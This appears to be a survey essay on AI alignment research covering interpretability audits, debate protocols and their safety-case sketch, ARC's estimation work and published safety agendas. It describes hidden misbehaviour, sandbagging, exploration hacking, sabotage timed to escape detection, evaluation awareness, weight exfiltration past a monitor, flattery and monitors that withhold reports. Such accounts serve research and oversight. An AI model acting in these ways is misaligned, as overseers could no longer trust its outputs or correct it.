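Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, but an auditor rarely needs to explain everything a model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar test, and that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If an auditor's suspicion involves a few hundred neurons, an AI agent could examine all of them.

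The main advantage of neurons for auditors is that they don't require training an autoencoder for each new model, which was the obstacle in the sandbagging audit. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. A probe trained on labelled examples therefore remains the better choice for a known problem.

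### When looking inside is worth the trouble

Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they leave the question open. Developers usually judge a model by what it does, and a model that deceives its testers could defeat this approach. But Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current interpretability methods can deal with such failures either. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation of a model could give its developer false confidence.

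The results from the 56 models support both points. Prompting a model in many different ways is the easiest way to find a behaviour that shows up in what it writes. The activation-based tools helped most on models that were already easy to audit and often made the agent perform worse on harder ones, even though interpretability ought to be most useful when a model hides the behaviour well. Natural language autoencoders weren't among the tools, so it would be useful to test them on the hardest of those models.

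The evidence for interpretability is better where a model's outputs can't answer the question even in principle. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it can no longer answer questions about it. A wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it has learned to suppress it. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons in models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the weights are released, someone who downloads them may be able to undo the suppression.

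Outputs may also become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Anthropic announced the change on 3 December, a year after a very similar one at Google DeepMind.

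The two largest interpretability teams have both given up complete explanation of models as their main short-term aim, although new work on neurons makes it look more achievable than it did a year ago. This change makes sense if models are about to become harder to monitor from the outside. A developer deciding next month whether to release a model can use a tool that catches some hidden misbehaviour, if it knows how often the tool fails. But it can't yet treat finding nothing as proof that the model has no hidden misbehaviour.

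## Looking for proofs that training can make AI systems honest

Unlike auditors, who examine a model after training, some theorists try to prove in advance that a certain way of training will produce an honest system if particular conditions hold. They then ask whether real training can meet those conditions. The best-developed example is debate, in which two AI systems argue over a question and a weaker judge decides who has won.

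Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means judging AI work that people can't reliably check unaided. In reinforcement learning, a grader who can't tell a sound research report from a convincing but false one will reward both, and the false kind may be easier for the model to produce. Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, drew a comparison with the board game Go in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A Go program that trains against a single weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player.

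### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One system gives an answer, the other attacks it, and the judge's verdict determines their rewards. They hoped that lying would be a losing strategy, because an opponent of similar ability can expose the lie.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow it down to one disputed point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing through it, the opponent disputes a single step that relies on an outside library, and the only question left is which version of the library is in use. A person can check that in a minute without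 reading the rest of the code.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and each round of debate halves the disputed part, ten rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step. The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" proved that with perfect debaters, who have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

Debate has also done well in some experiments. In the original paper, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated hard questions about a text the judge hadn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the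 wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, up from 48% and 60% without help.

In both experiments with texts, the debaters had read the text and the judges hadn't, so a debater could often settle a point by quoting it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) says that the gains have not carried over to experiments in which the judge has the same information as the debaters, or nearly the same. That case is more important because a very capable system's main advantage over its judge would be in reasoning, and the judge could have every document and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Current models are also poor debaters. Irving says that their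 arguments fall apart after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue a point for hours.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Experiments with human debaters exposed a deeper problem, which researchers call obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block all but one. In the remaining one, the dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, and the other would reply that a real mistake ought to be easy to point out.

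Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and each one looks 99.9% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%, so the conclusion is more likely false than true. But whichever step the honest debater challenges, the judge will almost certainly find it sound, and the dishonest debater will win.

A debater can also create this situation on purpose. For example, the debate might be about whether a number is prime, when the number is the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but no known method for ordinary computers can find its factors in a reasonable time, and some encryption relies on this. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims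 is false, but to show which, the honest debater would have to find a factor.

Making the systems more capable doesn't remove the problem, since there will always be questions too hard for them. Irving thinks the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed avoiding it by making the debater write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, that nobody has to produce or read the complete argument.

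### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer protocol, the system that doubts the argument no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the system that makes the argument the prover and the one that doubts it the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
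2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

In each round the prover receives a payment, which the estimator loses:

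payment = s × (v − p)

Here p is the disputed probability, and s is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, v is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 if false. In earlier rounds, v is drawn at random using the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, so an estimator whose probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next loses reward. The prover also gets a starting reward based on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

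Suppose the estimator gives a true claim only a 30% probability. The prover calls this too low, the person confirms the claim, and the prover earns 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

Suppose a false argument rests on ten subclaims. Exactly one is wrong, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% probability and adds that they can't all be true. If the prover picks one and calls 90% too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. Under the old rules, the honest side would have had to name the false subclaim, with only a one in ten chance of being right.

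The estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

In this formula ε is the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If ten subclaims must all be true, a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. For a chain of 1,000 steps ρ is 1,000, and the conclusion could be certainly false even if the doubt about each step is only 0.1%. Arguments from accumulated evidence are much less fragile. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so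 ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover can answer all its subclaims and has a stable argument, it can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of rounds, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator can limit its average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that is right 60% of the time would get at most about 60% of what an honest one can guarantee, so it has a reason to be right more often. The second result doesn't need stability. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the protocol rejects them, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

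Stability also affects how long training takes. If each of three rounds has ten subclaims, a critic that guesses would need about 10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000 ordinary debates to catch one flaw. With ρ = 4, the new protocol needs about 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 debates to give a useful training signal, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it in the proof requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it, and real training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The proof's upper bound on the computing power the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, or about a billionfold for ten. An actual estimator might need far less, but the guarantee that it needs only moderately more computing power than the prover is meaningful only if the prover uses a few subclaims at a time.

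An early preprint had a mistake in the main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The complexity theorists Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are now co-authors. The July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

### Turning a safety argument into research problems

Even a correct theorem about debate wouldn't show that a particular AI system is safe. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case to find out what evidence a developer would still need. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually write one for a system they have built, but this one is for a system that doesn't exist yet.

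Their imaginary system does AI research inside a company, somewhat better than people can. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims.

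| Claim | Main gap | A problem it gives researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | The system may avoid strategies that it doesn't want training to reinforce | Train models to do this on purpose, and test ways to stop them |
| A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers | Arguments may be unstable, and human judges may make consistent mistakes | Find ways to turn unstable arguments into stable ones |
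| The system stays accurate while the company uses it | Retraining comes too late if a single error could be disastrous | Use debate to check possible actions before the system takes one |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | The system may choose when to make its errors | Make the system choose at random among equally good answers |

The first two claims together would give what UK AISI calls an asymptotic guarantee. This is a proof that a training process with enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human judgements, will produce a system that meets a specification. Here, the specification is that the system answers wrongly at most a small fraction of the time.

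Training can't reinforce behaviour that a model never tries. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids some strategies during training so that they aren't rewarded and don't become habits. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable defence a major gap. They suggest holding one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back. Learning theorists could also help by studying which solutions training tends to reach and how reinforcement learning selects among strategies.

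The second claim gives complexity theorists the clearest problems. In some areas of theoretical computer science, threshold theorems show how to turn a fragile computation into a robust one, and UK AISI would like something similar for arguments in ordinary language. Meanwhile, experimenters could slightly change some subclaims in real debates and see how often the outcome changes. Other gaps concern the judge. The judge's random mistakes should average out during training, but a system could learn to exploit a consistent bias. A prover might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice.

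A simple example shows why the last claim is difficult. Suppose the system makes errors in 0.1% of its actions, takes 1,000 actions in each run, and needs five bad actions in the same run to sabotage a paper. If the errors occur at random, only about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But over 1,000 runs the system makes about 1,000 errors, and it could save five of them for the paper that matters most without raising its error rate above 0.1%. Frequent retraining and resetting the data centre should make this harder, but an average error rate alone can't rule it out.

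Buhl and colleagues accept that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that it covers only settings where a few errors can do little damage. The sketch is more useful as a research plan. A complexity theorist can work on stability without knowing how to prevent exploration hacking, and a psychologist can study judges' mistakes without understanding either. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* similarly divides alignment more widely into questions for separate disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental.

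*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from the practice they are based on. In other safety-critical industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, whereas most AI safety cases justify a finished system at release. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which precedes the system and includes retraining during use. But the sketch analyses only one form of harm in detail, and a real safety case would also have to cover malicious code and escape from the data centre.

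In June 2026 Irving and other members of UK AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit, to found Resolution. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what neural networks learn and how well it carries over to new data. By October, Resolution's AI agents had formalised a theorem that the theory depends on, writing its proof in a language that a computer can check. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that a researcher and the agents planned the work in a 112-page document, and that the agents then wrote some 600,000 lines in about a week, using an estimated $135,000 worth of model time. The theorem was already known and has nothing to do with honesty. But Resolution can now use the resulting library to extend the theory automatically, and the theory might eventually help to show whether debate training reaches the outcome that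 the proofs about debate describe.

### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

Debate theory studies only the incentives of the two systems, not what happens inside them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit headed by Paul Christiano, wants mathematical explanations of what goes on inside a network. Developers normally run a model many times to estimate how often it misbehaves, which works badly for very rare behaviour. ARC hopes to calculate the rate from the network's structure, without having to observe a failure.

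This would be possible only if a network's behaviour always has an explanation. ARC made that idea precise for simple circuits in its computational no-coincidence conjecture. For example, a circuit might turn 30 bits into 30 other bits without ever giving two inputs the same output. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should do so. If none did, it would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless the circuit's structure prevented it.

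The conjecture is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check. The program must also reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits, so that it can't just accept every explanation it is given. Similarly, if a network never does something terrible on a vast number of inputs, ARC would like a checkable reason why. However, the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, and finding it could still be hopelessly slow. UK AISI listed settling the conjecture among its open problems in May 2025.

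ARC has since concentrated on the more practical goal of beating random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, which holds that for any computation with a random input, some method can use the computation's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling does.

In a simple case, a neuron receives a random number from the standard bell curve and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Someone who estimates the neuron's average output from 100 runs will typically be off by about 0.06. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes 100 times as many runs. A mathematician can instead calculate the exact average, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

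*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method that does something similar for whole networks of a simple type. For wide networks with random weights, as networks have before training, the method is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. Hilton compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

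ARC's hoped-for route to safety depends on that step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how researchers would track the structure that training adds to a model as it forms, and use what they find to improve the estimate. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce it. Following the structure as it forms could also avoid a slow search for an explanation after training. But a trained language model is far more complicated than anything ARC has handled this way, and somebody would still have to define "catastrophic" and describe the inputs the model will receive.

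On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger version of the principle is false. With sampling, the squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so its sum over all t grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that some estimator based on structure always keeps that sum finite, which would make it strictly better than sampling. Hilton and colleagues found estimators that do this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle only requires an estimator to match sampling, so the counterexample doesn't refute it. However, ARC's plan can't rely on the stronger advantage everywhere, and ARC will have to find out which computations allow it.

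### Agent foundations and MIRI's change of course

The oldest of the three programmes, usually called agent foundations, studies what it means for a system to reason and act well, whatever the system is made of. It grew out of MIRI's 2014 agenda.

MIRI's best-known result is *Logical Induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It answers much of one question from MIRI's agenda, which was how to reason about logical facts without the computing power to settle them. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove them. If other programs treat those probabilities as prices and bet against them, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The estimator in a debate similarly needs probabilities that a prover with limited computing power can't exploit.

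Demski and Garrabrant describe a broader problem in *Embedded Agency* (2018). Standard theories of decision-making assume that an agent stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and its own actions can change how it thinks. These are real gaps in the theory, but nobody has yet shown how filling them would change the training of a language model.

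MIRI also began other technical research in 2017 and kept most of it private. In 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before AI became dangerous. Its agent foundations team left that year to continue independently. MIRI's leaders had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time, but that doesn't imply they thought the questions were unimportant.

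The organisation's view of the danger has hardened since then. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. At a conference in August 2026, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky told Irving that current human institutions probably could not align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Although MIRI is no longer involved in agent foundations, Resolution lists it among the areas it wants to pursue.

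### Whether the proofs will hold for real training

The proofs about debate depend on assumptions that may not hold in real training. The prover must be able to answer its own subclaims and find a stable argument, and the person at the end must judge correctly. Training must also reach the right equilibrium, a state in which neither system can do better by changing its strategy. Theorists have proved that some simple reinforcement learning algorithms reach good solutions, but they have no such proof for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to produce one.

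It argues that the theorems are useful anyway, because developers can try to bring training closer to the conditions the theorems require. Experimenters can also use those conditions to decide what to measure. Without the stability condition, few people would think to test whether small changes to subclaims change the outcome of a debate. Theorists can also assume a superhuman debater and work out what it would do, which experiments on present models can't show. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), whose founders include cryptographers, adds that testing can find failures but can't establish that whole classes of them are absent.

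This reply is more convincing for negative results than for positive ones. If a method rewards dishonesty even when everything works as intended, developers have good reason to avoid it, because more capable models are more likely to discover the dishonest strategy. A proof that honesty is the winning strategy under ideal conditions is much weaker evidence about a real model. Researchers also need experiments to find problems that theorists haven't imagined. Barnes discovered obfuscated arguments by watching people debate, and the mathematical account came later.

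Whether the assumptions must hold exactly or only approximately depends on what alignment turns out to be like. Irving described two possibilities in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Alignment may be a security problem, in which case a capable system will look for any broken assumption and exploit it. Or it may be more like navigation, where training that starts close enough to good behaviour tends to settle into it, and the assumptions would only need to hold approximately. Irving doesn't know which is right, and thinks the answer may depend on how people train and use the systems.

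Irving says AI companies do very little of this theory because decades of experience have taught them that experiments work. Automation may make theory more attractive, since computers can check proofs but not most other research. For example, a proof checker could have caught the mistake in the first version of the debate theorem, but it couldn't have determined whether real arguments are stable, or whether stability is the right condition to study. Irving said in June that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Christiano, whose organisation works on theory, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

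Experiments would probably provide the most useful next evidence on debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central question is how to bring the protocol's main features into language model training. Researchers could start with questions whose answers they know and measure how often a model can find a stable argument for a true answer. If it rarely can, the protocol will reject too many true answers to be useful, even though the theorem is correct.

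## What the published research agendas ask for

UK AISI's sketch of a safety case turned one argument about debate into a list of problems for other researchers. Companies, governments and groups of scientists also publish broader lists, called research agendas, of the problems they most want people to work on. How useful an agenda is to a researcher depends on what its authors worry about and what they expect future AI systems to be like.

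### Five agendas and their assumptions

The broadest recent agenda is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies. The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The new edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents has shown that prevention isn't enough. Research on resilience includes work on repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of incidents.

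Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a large part of the reason. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment that filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. This made the model over ten times as resistant to learning the material later as methods applied after training did. Further training can undo the best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model within a few hundred steps. If developers release dangerous models with safeguards this weak, other people have to prepare for the misuse.

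Google DeepMind's agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It considers only harms large enough to significantly damage humanity, and sorts them into four kinds by who is at fault. In misuse, a person intends the harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. The third kind is harm that a system causes by mistake, and the fourth is harm that arises from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The agenda leaves out the last two, because Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and because harms from interactions often call for new norms or institutions.

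They also state their assumptions, which makes the agenda unusually easy to criticise. They see nothing that would stop AI at human ability, so they want AI to help people supervise AI systems. They think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that fit how companies already train models. They think AI might speed up its own development, in which case it may also have to do more of the safety work. They assume that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them, so developers can test their methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

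Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) is a looser collection of open problems described by members of its Alignment Science team. The company called it a "tasting menu". It includes many problems that Anthropic would like solved but has no capacity to work on, so it is a poor guide to the company's own research.

*Our Research Agenda*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government-backed organisation is well placed to reduce. Its six subjects include cyberattacks, other crime, manipulation and autonomous systems. The institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret, and the agenda gives no details of its work on dual-use science.

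OpenAI has published less of this kind. In late 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) listed the company's public alignment agenda as "None". The nearest thing since then is an essay by its chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes the company's main research bets and calls for slower development where safety methods fall behind. In April, OpenAI (2026) invited outsiders to apply for a safety fellowship and named a much wider range of subjects, including ethics, robustness, privacy and the oversight of agents.

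| Author | Main worry | Assumption about future systems | Leading research requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and Mindermann, for the Singapore meeting | Misuse, malfunction and loss of control | Agents will become more autonomous, and dangerous abilities will spread through models with weak safeguards | Tests that work on models that recognise them, safer open-weight models, resilience to incidents |
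| Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Severe harm from misuse or misalignment | Powerful systems may arrive by 2030 and exceed human ability, without large sudden jumps | Oversight with AI help, robust training, monitoring, security |
| Anthropic | Mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control | Systems will work in high-stakes settings that developers can't anticipate | Measures of alignment, study of models' reasoning, monitoring, oversight of systems smarter than people |
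| UK AI Security Institute | Severe, widespread harm and threats to national security | Models may become able to cause catastrophes by themselves | Tests of dangerous abilities, and of whether models can get round controls |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | People losing control as AI drives its own development | The next few years may bring jumps as large as recent ones, or larger | Alignment that carries over to new situations, better monitoring, automated alignment research |

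All five concentrate on technical work. Casper and Mindermann exclude policy research, and Shah and colleagues call their agenda "only half of the picture" because governance may matter at least as much. For example, if one developer prevents misuse and another doesn't, an attacker can use the second developer's model. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, covers more policy and governance. Its 18 priority areas include policy frameworks, cooperation between governments and companies, and the governance of agents, as well as security engineering.

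### Better tests and AI overseers

The agendas agree most on the need for better evaluations. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do. Casper and Mindermann give the example of GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI's tests failed to catch its tendency to flatter users so heavily that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. They also cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products.

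Anthropic asks what evidence would make a developer comfortable widely releasing a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Testing the model in more laboratory scenarios would help only to the extent that they resemble the situations in which it will be used.

The AI Security Institute breaks a dangerous ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into the smaller abilities it requires and tests each one. In one of its 50 tasks, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. These tests can give early warning, because a model may acquire some of the smaller abilities long before it has the full one. But a model may pass every test and still be unable to combine the abilities, or it may manage without one it lacks.

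Evaluation awareness makes reassuring results harder to trust. After testing Claude 4.6, Apollo Research concluded that the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable evidence of alignment. Casper and Mindermann want researchers to remove the clues that let models recognise tests and to watch for suspicious behaviour while a test runs. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will one day expose a model that only tries to look aligned, though in 2025 they thought the methods were too immature. Pachocki wants models to keep their values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. That would make evaluation awareness harmless, but to check that a model's values held, a developer would still need a test the model couldn't recognise.

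Most of the agendas also ask for ways to use AI to oversee AI. Shah and colleagues set the ambitious goal of oversight as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on them. Debate is one way to approach that goal.

Anthropic describes the difficulty in terms of R, the score that a fallible grader gives an answer, and R*, the score the answer deserves. Suppose the grader judges one answer in ten wrongly. If the mistakes are random, correct answers earn the reward nine times in ten and incorrect ones one time in ten, so training still favours correct answers. But if the grader always accepts a certain kind of impressive, false argument, a model can learn to produce that kind of argument every time. The grader's overall error rate may look the same at first in both cases. Anthropic suggests using AI assistants trained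 on R to help build a more accurate signal, R′, and then repeating the process. This can work only if the assistants notice errors that the original grader missed, and an assistant trained on R may have learned to make the same errors.

Developers already use AI in their internal oversight, including for safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann worry that people may struggle to understand and check the resulting system. Shah and colleagues add that an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and decide not to report what it detects.

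The companies disagree about how far to automate alignment research. Shah and colleagues treat automation as a way to speed up the research, and distinguish their approach from OpenAI's, which made automated alignment research a central aim. Pachocki's essay suggests that this is still OpenAI's position, since its first priority is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. That plan depends on being able to tell when the AI is ready. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgement, which is a reason for caution.

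### Theory, time and present harms

How much theory an agenda includes depends mainly on how much time its authors think they have. Shah and colleagues chose methods that a company could put into practice quickly, even if they have "rough edges". They think agent foundations and formal methods are worth pursuing, but as longer-term bets outside a company's main plan. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For Pachocki, testing alignment methods by experiment is therefore arguably even more important than the methods themselves.

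This reliance on experiments is justified only if progress is gradual, and even gradual progress may be too fast. Suppose each new model is a modest step beyond the last, and developers need two months to test a safety method on it. If a new model arrives every six months, they have time to find a failure and repair it before the next one. If research speeds up sixfold, a new model arrives every month, and two more will be ready by the time they finish testing the first, even though each step is no larger than before. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger and therefore expect AI to take on more of the safety work. Their plan then depends on AI becoming good at safety research before progress is too fast for people to follow.

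Theorists might avoid this problem by proving results that also hold for future systems. Casper and Mindermann include such work but are cautious about it. Formal methods could prove particular properties of AI-written code or of software that contains an AI system, but they can't yet give strong assurances about how a leading model will behave. In practice, the two approaches are partly a division of labour. UK AISI supports theoretical work such as its debate programme. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution to the Alignment Project, an outside fund, partly to support conceptual work beyond the leading companies.

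The Singapore agenda also includes research on systems that would be easier to control because they lack autonomy, generality or intelligence. A robotic lawnmower, for example, is highly autonomous but can do only one simple thing. A system that has all three is the hardest to control. Researchers can limit autonomy by confining an agent to a closed environment, generality by removing dangerous knowledge, and intelligence by using a weaker model where one is good enough. Casper and Mindermann also suggest using AI systems that don't act as agents to check the ones that do. But companies have a strong commercial reason to build capable general agents, so this research is more likely to change how people use AI for particular jobs than to stop anyone building such agents.

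The agendas differ most in how they treat harm that is already happening. Casper and Mindermann include fake sexual images and the effects of chatbots on vulnerable people in their agenda. They think the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In these cases, better incentives may achieve more than further research.

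Shah and colleagues exclude harms that happen regularly, since developers can observe them and respond. With a catastrophe, they argue, waiting for evidence is too dangerous. They accept that researchers may therefore spend years on a defence that turns out to be unnecessary or impossible to use. The AI Security Institute studies both kinds of harm, including ordinary crime and loss of control.

The evidence for present harms is better than the evidence for loss of control. Casper and Mindermann cite a study of posts by ChatGPT users that showed a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence almost six months before journalists reported it. No comparable record exists for loss of control, and they describe assessing that risk as more prediction than empirical science. However, researchers can measure some of the abilities that loss of control would require, such as resisting shutdown. Jha and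 colleagues point out that the difference is one of degree, because predicting how a chatbot will change society also requires speculation.

The agendas also divide their effort differently between making models trustworthy and limiting the damage if they are not.

### One word for different aims

Some apparent agreement comes from using "alignment" in different ways. Suppose a developer orders its model to deceive the public, and the model obeys. By Shah and colleagues' definition this isn't misalignment, because the developer intended the harm. Pachocki, who wants an aligned AI to act with honesty, integrity and "love for humanity", would call the model well aligned with its goal but badly aligned in its values. OpenAI also separates goals from values in its organisation. Its alignment science team works on following instructions, honesty and robustness, while other efforts focus on values.

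The distinction Jha and colleagues drew between reliable, socially beneficial and controllable AI matters for choosing research. Casper and Mindermann want to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. One way to do this is to give the model better access to the facts, so that it can contradict a user with a dangerous delusion. But Jha and colleagues warn that this could also make the model more aware of its own situation, which would help a misaligned model evade oversight. Someone worried about concentrated power might object that the same change lets a company's model overrule what people believe.

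Jha and colleagues also consider the objection that such conflicts are rare. They agree that some methods, such as filtering training data, can serve several aims at once. Outside evaluations can too, but they vary so much that a regulator may order the wrong kind. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between the meanings of alignment, and an audit for demographic bias does not test whether a model can copy itself. The agendas all ask for better evaluations, but they may therefore differ on what to evaluate. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they are trying to align, and with what.

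"Resilience" has a similar problem. In the Singapore agenda it means preparing society for AI failures and misuse. The AI Security Institute uses "societal resilience" for the risks that emerge as AI becomes widely used and affects the economy and society. A researcher could work on either without contributing much to the other.

### How many people work on each problem

An agenda lists proposed research, which may be very different from what researchers are doing. Arb Research's review gives a rough picture of their actual work. It organises about 800 links by research direction and, for many directions, estimates the number of full-time staff. These estimates are very approximate because the reviewers are not specialists in most of the subjects, spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

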